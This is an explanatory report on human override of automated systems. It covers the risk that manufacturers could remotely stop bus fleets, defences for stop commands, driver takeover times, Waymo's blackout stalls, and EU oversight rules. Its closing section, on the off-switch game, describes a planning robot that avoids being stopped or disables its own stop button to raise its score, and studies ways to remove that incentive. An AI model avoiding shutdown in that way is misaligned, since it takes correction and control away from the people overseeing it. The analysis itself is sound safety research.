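### One device or a whole fleet

Movia, the public transport company for eastern Denmark, had 262 buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong in daily service in November 2025. They made up 43% of its electric buses, according to *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a briefing from Copenhagen's finance department (Økonomiforvaltningen).

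In an invented example, each bus wrongly stopped on the road costs €500 in towing and delays. The operator has 30 spare buses, so every stopped bus beyond the first 30 also loses a day's service worth €5,000. Stopping one bus costs €500, but stopping all 262 costs 262 × €500 + 232 × €5,000, or about €1.29 million, which is almost ten times as much per bus.

The expected-loss test can miss this difference if it counts only the average number of false stops. If each bus independently stops needlessly on one day in 1,000, the false stops cost about €131 a day on average. If all 262 buses stop together once every 1,000 days, the average number of stops is the same, but the average cost rises to about €1,290 a day. A designer should therefore estimate the risk of a fleet-wide stop separately.

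An attacker can also stop vehicles when they are needed most. Buses, for example, have a defined role in Norway's emergency planning, including evacuations (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026, *ITS Norway mener*). Lim (2026) argues in *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* that just threatening to disable a country's transport may be enough to influence what that country does.

Denmark's civil security agency advised Movia to consider whether one compromised component shared by many buses could enable an attack on the whole fleet. It added that any manufacturer's components could have such a weakness, and that it knew of no case of anyone remotely deactivating an electric bus.

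### The Ruter test

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, investigated how much access a manufacturer has to its buses. It took a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. Ruter writes in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that it wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether the supplier's digital access could affect the bus.

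The cameras had no internet connection. The Yutong bus could receive software updates wirelessly, but the VDL bus could not. A Romanian SIM card connected the Yutong bus to the mobile network and gave the manufacturer direct access to each bus for updates and diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

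The words "in theory" matter because Ruter had found a route to the power supply but no case of someone using it. Ruter later confirmed that it had no record of any incident, as electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* reports. It also said that nobody could drive the buses remotely, according to the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Some coverage, such as AFP's *Chinese buses have major security flaw, says Oslo operator* (2025), went too far by describing software that could let the manufacturer or "nefarious actors" take control of the vehicle.

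Intruders might have been able to exploit the manufacturer's access. Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform whose customers include Yutong. Ruter says the provider has since dealt with them.

The bus was fairly easy to protect because only one route connected its critical functions to the outside world. Ruter began developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the bus. But Breivik and Tjomsland note that manufacturers encrypt their updates and treat them as intellectual property, so an operator might be able to delay an update but not read it. The delay would also hold up urgent security fixes.

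### Yutong's denial and the official reviews

Yutong said it was technically impossible to control or deactivate its European buses from China. According to electrive, the company said the unit handling the data connection has no physical link to steering, propulsion or braking. It also said updates need the operator's approval and change only comfort functions, displays and diagnostics.

Much of this is compatible with Ruter's findings, since Ruter did not claim that Yutong could steer a bus. The disagreement is over the power supply. A bus loses drive power if its battery disconnects, even if nobody can control its brakes remotely. With Yutong's cooperation, an independent laboratory could settle the question by trying to shut down the battery over the mobile link and publishing the result.

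Britain's transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told a parliamentary committee in a letter of 22 May 2026 that the risk to British buses was under control, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Yutong made just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses, and technicians update them in workshops, not remotely. routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025) reports that Pelican, Yutong's UK dealer, had already said that over-the-air updates were unavailable on the buses it sold and that it needed the operator's written permission for each update.

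Buyers seem able to negotiate the manufacturer's access to their buses. Ruter's bus accepted updates over the air. Canberra's transport authority never enabled such updates on its Yutong buses and installs new software itself, according to Steel (2025), in *Answer to question on notice*. In Singapore, Lim reports, only authorized staff using a cable can update public buses.

Workshop updates are slower than remote ones. If British garages updated 20 buses a day, an urgent fix would take 30 days to reach all 600. Operators would also still have to trust the manufacturer, because a technician could unknowingly install software that shuts the bus down on a chosen date.

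A review for Movia by the consultancy EY found no documented reason to consider Chinese buses a greater cybersecurity risk than others. But EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* notes that EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, so the review is better evidence about manufacturers' procedures than about what their buses can do. Movia now wants clearer contract terms on remote access and updates.

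The same dispute has arisen over cars. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) describes how the security company simulated a car manufacturer's remote access to show how someone could abuse it. BYD, the Chinese manufacturer, objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed* (2026). Fortify Labs started from the manufacturer's access and didn't try to break in from outside, so its work provides little evidence of how easily a stranger could get in. Gasgoo's *European Parliament Members Call for Assessment of BYD Vehicle Security Risks* (2026) reports that 14 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission in November 2026 to assess whether BYD vehicles pose a security threat.

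### Removing the SIM card

Pelican told worried operators that they could unplug the SIM card without affecting how the bus drives. They would still lose the services that depend on the connection. Yutong (2025) advertises a fleet platform that tracks each bus and monitors more than 100 measurements. Operators use such data to predict breakdowns, and passenger apps use it to show where the bus is. Without the connection, the manufacturer also can't send a security fix or halt a bus with a dangerous battery. If the bus has a driver, a phone call to the depot could replace the remote stop, but it would be slower.

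Removing the SIM card might not isolate the bus. Breivik and Tjomsland stress that Ruter never demonstrated this measure and only suggested disconnecting the whole communication module. Signals can also arrive by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a SIM built into a chip can be hard to find. Norwegian researchers planned further tests for autumn 2026.

A better compromise may be a gateway that lets data out of the bus but blocks incoming commands. The operator would still get tracking and maintenance data and would lose only remote updates and remote stops.

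### Defences and their costs

Operators can make a remote stop harder to abuse, but most defences also make a genuine stop slower or less reliable.

| Defence | What it limits | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated, time-stamped commands | Forged commands and replays of old ones | A wrong clock or expired key blocks a genuine stop |
| A cap on devices per command | How many devices an attacker stops before someone notices | The last device stops late |
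| Approval by two people | Harm from one stolen password or dishonest employee | Everyone waits for the second person |
| Local refusal | Stops on a railway crossing or in a tunnel | A faulty sensor delays a necessary stop |
| Logs the owner can read | Secret or disputed stops | No delay, but no prevention either |

To authenticate a command, the sender attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The device checks the code and ignores the command if the code is wrong. Each device needs its own key, or a thief who extracts the key from one bus can stop every bus that shares it. The server must also check which devices the sender may control, which DJI's servers failed to do for the Romo vacuums.

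A time stamp lets a device reject a genuine command that an attacker has recorded and sent again later. But if the device rejects commands more than 10 seconds old and its clock runs 15 seconds fast, it will also reject a genuine stop. The limit can be looser for stops than for restarts, because a replayed stop usually causes only a delay, while a replayed restart could crush someone's hand. An expired key on the operator's server is more serious, since every device might reject stops at once. Regular test stops would reveal the problem before an emergency.

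Suppose a cap allows the operator to stop ten buses a minute. If staff notice an attacker after five minutes, the attacker will have stopped about 50 buses instead of all 262. In a real emergency, the last bus would receive its command after 26 minutes, so the operator should stop the buses in most danger first. The cap has to be enforced by a separate gateway, because an attacker who controls the main server could remove a cap enforced there.

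Buying from several manufacturers sets a more permanent limit on how many vehicles one attack could stop. Norway's government is considering a cap on Chinese buses (Solberg, 2026, *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser*). Without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses could come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation by 2033. Movia estimated that using European electric buses instead of Chinese ones would add 2.2–4.5% to operators' costs. Switching would add little protection if the different makes shared a modem or an update platform.

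Two-person approval makes sense for fleet-wide stops, but it would be too slow for a single robot that has trapped someone. If each manager answers within five minutes 90% of the time, two named managers will both answer in time only 81% of the time. If any two of five can approve the stop, the figure rises to 99.95%. If each of the five has a 1% chance of losing their credentials to a thief, requiring two approvals instead of one cuts the chance that the thief can stop the fleet from 4.9% to 0.1%. A convincing fake email sent to all five managers could undo much of that advantage.

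Local refusal lets the device, or the person driving it, delay a remote stop. A bus could signal its driver to pull over and then stay off once parked. An attack on the fleet would still cancel services but would not leave buses without power in tunnels. However, a bus with an overheating battery would also keep moving for a few more minutes. On a driverless device, the delay needs a time limit, because a sensor that wrongly detects a railway crossing could otherwise block the stop indefinitely.

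A readable log lets owners and operators check afterwards which commands a device received. With one, the owner of the disabled iLife vacuum would have seen the shutdown command on the first day. A bus operator could check whether any outside command had ever reached the battery controller. The operator should keep a copy of the log where the manufacturer cannot edit it.

### Logging in during an emergency

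Requiring a login for a remote stop makes it harder to misuse but slows down rescuers. Suppose a delivery robot has pinned someone's leg. A passer-by can press a button on the robot in two seconds. Entering a password and a code on a phone might take 30 seconds, and the passer-by has no account anyway. But if the remote stop needed no login, anyone on the internet could halt every robot in the fleet.

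Setting different rules for the two kinds of stop resolves much of the dilemma. A button on the device needs no login because the person pressing it has to be there in view of others and can stop only that device. An attacker who needed three minutes to walk to each of 262 buses would take about 13 hours to stop them all. A remote stop can reach the whole fleet in seconds, so it needs strong credentials, such as a password and a physical security key. If staff log in at the start of a shift, they can then confirm a stop just by touching the key, which takes about a second.

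Some rescuers are close to a device but can't reach its stop button, for example because the device is moving or on fire. If they phone the operator, the operator can check the danger instead of the caller's identity. If a remote worker sees through a robotaxi's cameras that a person is under it, that is enough reason to stop that car, whoever is calling. To confirm a request to stop the whole fleet, the operator should call the emergency services back on a number it already holds, even if this takes another minute.

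A short-range radio could also let anyone within a few metres stop a device for, say, one minute. A longer stop would require confirmation. A radio signal is weaker proof that someone is nearby than a button press, because an attacker can relay the signal from far away, so the device should limit how often it accepts such stops.

### When the manufacturer disables the product

Strong credentials don't protect owners from the manufacturer, which holds valid ones. *Regulation through “bricking”* (Tusikov, 2019) examines cases in which companies deliberately impair products they have sold. One such product was the Revolv hub, which connected household lights, garage door openers, motion sensors and thermostats. Nest bought Revolv in 2014 and ended the service in May 2016, which left the hubs inoperable. Nest offered refunds, but one owner complained that his security lights would no longer respond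 to motion.

The legal basis is usually a software licence. The customer buys the hardware but only gets permission to use the software, on terms the company writes. Under Nest's licence, the remedy for customers who did not want automatic updates was to stop using the product. The fitness tracker company Fitbit reserved the right to disable access to its service "at any time and without notice".

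Tusikov argues that agreeing to such terms is not meaningful consent, because few people read them and companies can change them later. For customers who object, switching may be expensive, or competitors' terms may be no better. US law gives companies particular freedom here, while other countries may set limits. Italy's competition authority, for example, fined Apple and Samsung in 2018 for deliberately slowing down phones.

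Manufacturers have reasons to keep some control. Tusikov accepts that remote updates are convenient and fix security flaws efficiently, and no company can run a server forever for a product it has stopped selling. But the hardware need not stop working when the service ends. A hub that can switch on a light over the home network could still do so after the server closes. The law could require this, along with a minimum support period that the seller states before purchase.

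Sending a command to disable a working product needs a stronger justification, such as a defect that endangers people or a request from the owner of a stolen device. Unless the danger is immediate, the owner should be able to object before the manufacturer sends the command.

Bus operators are even less free than Revolv's customers to stop using the product. Movia's contracts last up to 14 years, and it can't demand different buses partway through. Two United Nations regulations, which Britain recently adopted, require manufacturers to strengthen vehicles' cybersecurity and manage software updates. They make the manufacturer responsible for protecting the vehicle, so they offer little protection against a manufacturer that misuses its own access. A contract could reduce that risk by requiring both the manufacturer and the operator to approve any fleet-wide stop. The operator's own gateway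 would have to enforce the rule, because the manufacturer could rewrite any check in the bus's software.

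## Making sure a person can respond in time

Someone who has the right to use an override, and a secure way to send the command, still has to act before the harm occurs. They must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, reach the control and operate it. The device then takes time to stop. An override can prevent the harm only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + reaching + acting + stopping < time the hazard allows

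In the expected-loss test, *d* is the share of dangerous occasions on which this is true.

### An example in seconds and metres

Suppose a car is driving itself at 70 mph (31.3 m/s) while the driver reads a phone. The car detects a stationary lorry 200 m ahead, with no room to steer round it, and sounds an alarm. Once the driver brakes, the car slows at 6 m/s².

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
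|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| Understanding the situation | 0.9 s | 28 m |
| Deciding to brake | 0.5 s | 16 m |
| Moving a foot to the pedal | 0.8 s | 25 m |
| Pressing it | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 5.2 s | 82 m |
| Total | 7.9 s | 166 m |

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a driver who is holding a device and hears an alert needs 2.7 seconds on average to take over in an urgent situation. The first five stages add up to that average, but the split between them is invented.

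The car stops 34 m short of the lorry. At a constant 70 mph it would have hit the lorry after 6.4 seconds, less than the 7.9 seconds in the table, but braking slows the car. For a moving device, comparing distances is therefore better than comparing times.

The driver has at most 3.8 seconds to start braking, so the average driver brakes in time, with about a second to spare. But if response times have a standard deviation of 1 second and the usual long tail of slow responses, about 13% of drivers will brake too late. A driver who takes 5 seconds will hit the lorry at 77 km/h.

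The designer can gain time by having the car slow down before the driver responds. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment the alarm sounds, the driver has 7.5 seconds instead of 3.8. It would be very hard to gain that much time by making people react faster.

### Measured takeover times

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study measured the time from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

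Some studies compared two conditions directly. The table shows the average difference in takeover time.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time before the hazard arrives | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| An alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |

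The figures for closed eyes and for types of alert each come from five or fewer studies. The first row shows that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. They may use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow average doesn't always mean that they couldn't have responded faster.

Drivers under no pressure vary widely in how long they take to resume control from automation. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the automation, and prompted them at random moments to take control. According to Claims Journal (2017), they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 59 m in the shortest of those times and 804 m in the longest. Those reading took longer and varied more than those monitoring. Stanton argues in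 the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers have to accommodate this full range rather than design for the mean or median.

Even the full range of response times from an experiment may be too narrow. Zhang and colleagues point out that averages leave out drivers who never responded. They add that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Almost all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Most also stopped timing when the driver first touched a pedal or the wheel, which can happen before the driver fully understands the situation.

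Faster takeovers can also be less safe. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter times to harder braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Some of this may be because dangerous situations force people to act fast. Zhang and colleagues' review found faster takeovers in urgent situations and slower ones in traffic, but the review of 51 studies found the reverse for both. A designer shouldn't rely on either effect without testing the actual device.

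### Why people who rarely intervene do it badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they can't automate. The operator then has to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it fails.

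People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited earlier research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. People are also poorly prepared to take over, because skills fade without use and they have had little practice. The situation is likely to be harder than normal, since something has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

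Later experiments suggest that drivers can watch the road and still fail to respond in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. They noticed the hazard but apparently expected the car to deal with it, so the failure was in understanding or deciding.

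Skills also fade unevenly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. An operator who can still steer a machine may therefore have lost the ability to tell when steering is needed.

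The loss of skill might begin within months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

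Excessive trust is hard to prevent because experience supports it. Someone who has watched a robot complete 10,000 deliveries safely is right to expect the next one to go well. But they can't learn from those deliveries which unusual circumstances would cause a failure.

### What training, drills and displays achieve

Practice helps people respond faster, at least briefly. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers took back control a full second sooner the second time, which is 31 m at 70 mph. But the second attempt usually came soon after the first, so we can't infer how fast people would respond after six uneventful months. Telling people about a device's limits seems to help less, judging by the drivers who crashed on the test track despite their instructions.

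Operators can keep the skill through regular drills. If a delivery robot needs an emergency stop once every two years, its operator gets almost no practice from real events, but a monthly drill gives 24 attempts in that time. The drill can also serve as the monthly test of the stop channel if the robot is moving at the time. Some drills should be unannounced, and some should present situations where the operator should not stop the robot. Otherwise operators practise pressing the button but not deciding whether to press it, and Casner and colleagues' results suggest they are more likely to lose the ability to decide.

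A good display shortens the earlier stages. In the review of 51 studies, alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times, and displays projected into the driver's line of sight with 14.8% shorter times. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts that also indicate the direction of the hazard did not speed up drivers, but they think such alerts might help people choose a better response. A household robot could show its next planned action, such as "taking the glass to the kitchen", so that someone can object before the arm moves.

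None of these measures helps if nobody responds, so the device needs a time limit after which it enters a safe state by itself.

### The San Francisco blackout

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so the person who helps it may be thousands of kilometres away and helping many other cars too. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars in service.

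Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before crossing, a precaution the company had introduced when it had far fewer cars. During a blackout one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests spiked and the staff fell behind. Cars waited for an answer where they stood, some of them in the middle of an intersection.

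Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars coped with the early part of the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reports. As the blackout continued into the evening, the cars encountered more dark traffic signals and sent more requests, so each answer took longer.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, which KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes as lasting two minutes or more. KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they seem to have confused stoppages with cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once.

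According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and emergency workers did this at least twice. Waymo's count is almost the same, with 62 cars retrieved by its roadside staff or tow trucks and two moved by emergency workers. SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

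City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. California's 30-second limit for answering such calls was not yet in force. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly.

Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told the hearing that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It also said that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

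Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff. Both wanted companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

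### How many remote staff a fleet needs

The average number of busy operators is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars whose requests take 30 seconds each, one request per car per hour would keep an average of about 8.3 operators busy.

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from each moving car | One every two hours | One every ten minutes |
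| Requests per hour | 500 | 6,000 |
| Operators busy | About 4 | 50 |
| Backlog with 10 operators | None that lasts | Grows by 4,800 an hour at first |

On an ordinary day, fewer than half of the ten operators are busy, but in the blackout all ten can answer only 1,200 of the 6,000 requests that arrive each hour.

The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. After ten minutes, about half the fleet would be stuck. The fleet would eventually settle at 200 cars moving and 800 waiting, with each wait lasting about 40 minutes.

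This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have paused earlier. Ten operators can keep only 200 cars moving, so the other 800 will stop either way. If the company withdraws them at the start, they can park at the kerb instead of stopping wherever they need an answer from an operator, which in a blackout is often an intersection. A company could automate the pause by refusing new trips whenever the average wait for an answer exceeds, say, one minute.

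Reducing the number of requests works as well as hiring more operators. If the cars could cross four out of five of those intersections without sending a request, the 6,000 requests would fall to 1,200 and ten operators could just keep up. They would still need some spare capacity, since requests arrive in bunches.

The number of agents alone may not explain what happened in San Francisco. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If a similar number were working in December, and each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second check, those checks spread evenly over six hours would have occupied only about ten agents at a time. The requests may have been much more concentrated or taken far longer, or many of the agents may have been busy with other cities or not qualified for the task.

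Another possibility is a badly organized queue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause delays that lead to more delays. Smith also noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival would then waste time, because the first car in the queue might be unable to move until staff had helped the tenth.

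Outsiders can't settle the question without Waymo's data. When California's Public Utilities Commission asked in January 2026 how many cars had stalled and when, Waymo declined to answer, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later submitted the count of stoppages. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that rate, a regulator can't do the multiplication above.

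The same Senate report criticizes Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, where the typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 milliseconds from its US centres. For a car waiting at a dark traffic signal, the extra tenth of a second matters far less than a queue of several minutes. The quality of the agents' answers also matters more than this delay. The report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Pressing staff to clear a backlog faster could cause more such mistakes.

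A car should also cope when no answer comes. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if remote staff don't respond, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo told the same senator that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. But the connection still works when requests are backlogged, so a watchdog timer on the connection would never run out. The timer should instead start when the car sends its request. Ideally, the car would send the request before reaching the intersection, while it still had somewhere to pull over.

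### What Waymo changed

Within days of the blackout, Waymo announced a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for emergency workers. At the March hearing, it said it had trained its hotline staff further, introduced a system for handling the most important problems first and made it easier to add staff during major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added, how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

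The software update addresses the cause of this spike, and the calculation above suggests it could be very effective. It does less for emergencies that disrupt the cars in other ways. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, several caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

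The following week, Waymo acted sooner, suspending all service in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Koopman had recommended something close to this eleven months earlier. An early pause leaves people who rely on robotaxis without them in bad weather, but it keeps the cars in depots and out of the path of ambulances.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

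European law will require some companies to plan for the human side of an override. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic management or electricity supply. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

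- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

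These duties match most of the stages of a human response, but they set no time limit. A company could give trained staff a working stop button and still have far too few staff during a blackout. The word "effectively" arguably rules this out. A provider could show compliance by comparing measured response times with the time the hazard allows. The duty about overreliance on the system is the hardest to meet. The test-track crashes suggest that a paragraph in a manual is unlikely to be enough. Drills in which the system gives a wrong answer would be more convincing.

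Article 14 will not apply directly to robotaxis, because the AI Act leaves vehicles to separate EU approval rules. Similar requirements for machines will come through the Machinery Regulation. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for other high-risk systems. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in electricity supply, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

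## Getting a planning or learning controller to accept a stop

A thermostat does nothing to avoid a stop, because its control rule doesn't depend on whether it will still be running in an hour. Switching it off may leave the room cold, but the rule doesn't compare that outcome with a warm room.

A planning controller uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each possible course of action, scores each prediction, and carries out the action with the highest score. Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 points for each parcel it delivers. The direct route passes a school, where people stop the robot on one trip in five, so the expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A detour around the school loses one point for the extra time and scores 9, so the robot takes the detour. If the robot could also disable its own stop button without losing points, doing so on the direct route would score 10.

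A controller has a "reason" to avoid a stop when avoiding it leads to a higher score, even if the controller has no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a remark by Stuart Russell, one of the team, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". To have such a reason, a controller needs a score that a stop would lower, a model or past experience that includes stops, and an action that makes stops less likely, none of which a thermostat has.

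*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists four proposals for removing a controller's incentive to avoid a stop. The first is to adjust its score so that it gains nothing by avoiding a stop, but according to Hadfield-Menell's team, this at best leaves it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. The second is to keep it from learning that stops exist, which is hard if it has cameras and works among people. The third is to make it score highest when it is off, which would leave it harmless but useless. The fourth is to make it uncertain about what people want, so that it can learn something about their wishes from a stop.

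### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study the fourth proposal in a game between a robot and a person. The robot moves first. It can act at once, leaving the person no chance to intervene. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by announcing its plan and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows what that is.

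Suppose a household robot finds a pile of papers on the kitchen table and could recycle them. There is a 90% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case recycling them is worth +10, and a 10% chance that someone needs them, in which case recycling them is worth −10.

| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (90%) | Someone needs them (10%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 8 |
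| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to someone who errs with probability *e* | 10 × (1 − *e*) | −10 × *e* | 9 − 10*e* |

A person who always judges correctly raises the average score from 8 to 9, because they prevent a loss of 10 on one occasion in ten. If they make mistakes at a rate of *e*, deferring to them gives an average score of 9 − 10*e*, which is more than 8 only if *e* is below 10%.

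That is also the chance that the robot's own preferred choice is wrong. The two are equal because, when the gain and the loss are the same size, deferring to the person helps only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would.

| Robot's confidence that acting is right | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
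| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version for a person who always judges correctly. Deferring to that person is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is certain, it has nothing to learn from the person, so even a small chance of human error makes deferring the worse choice.

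The robot must also treat the person's decision as evidence. If it assumed that people stopped it at random one time in ten, whatever the papers were, deferring would be worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Acting at once would then look better, however uncertain the robot was.

Most actions have more than two possible values. For a robot whose belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, Hadfield-Menell's team derive the gain from deferring:

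Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × *P*(*C*)

Here *π* is the chance that the person allows the action, *π*′ is how steeply that chance rises as the action gets better, and E[*π*′] is the average of *π*′ over the robot's belief. *P*(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because the person's decisions depend on the action's value. With a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6, as in the papers example, a perfect judge adds about 0.25 points. Doubling the standard deviation to 12 raises that to about 1.8.

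For a fallible person, the formula needs a model of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. In their model, the probability that a person allows an action of value *U* is *π* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)). If *β* is 2, the person wrongly blocks an action worth 1 point 38% of the time, but one worth 10 points less than 1% of the time. The assumption is plausible for someone with time to think, but it fits emergencies poorly, as the Überlingen collision showed.

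In the game, deferring to a person isn't always the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

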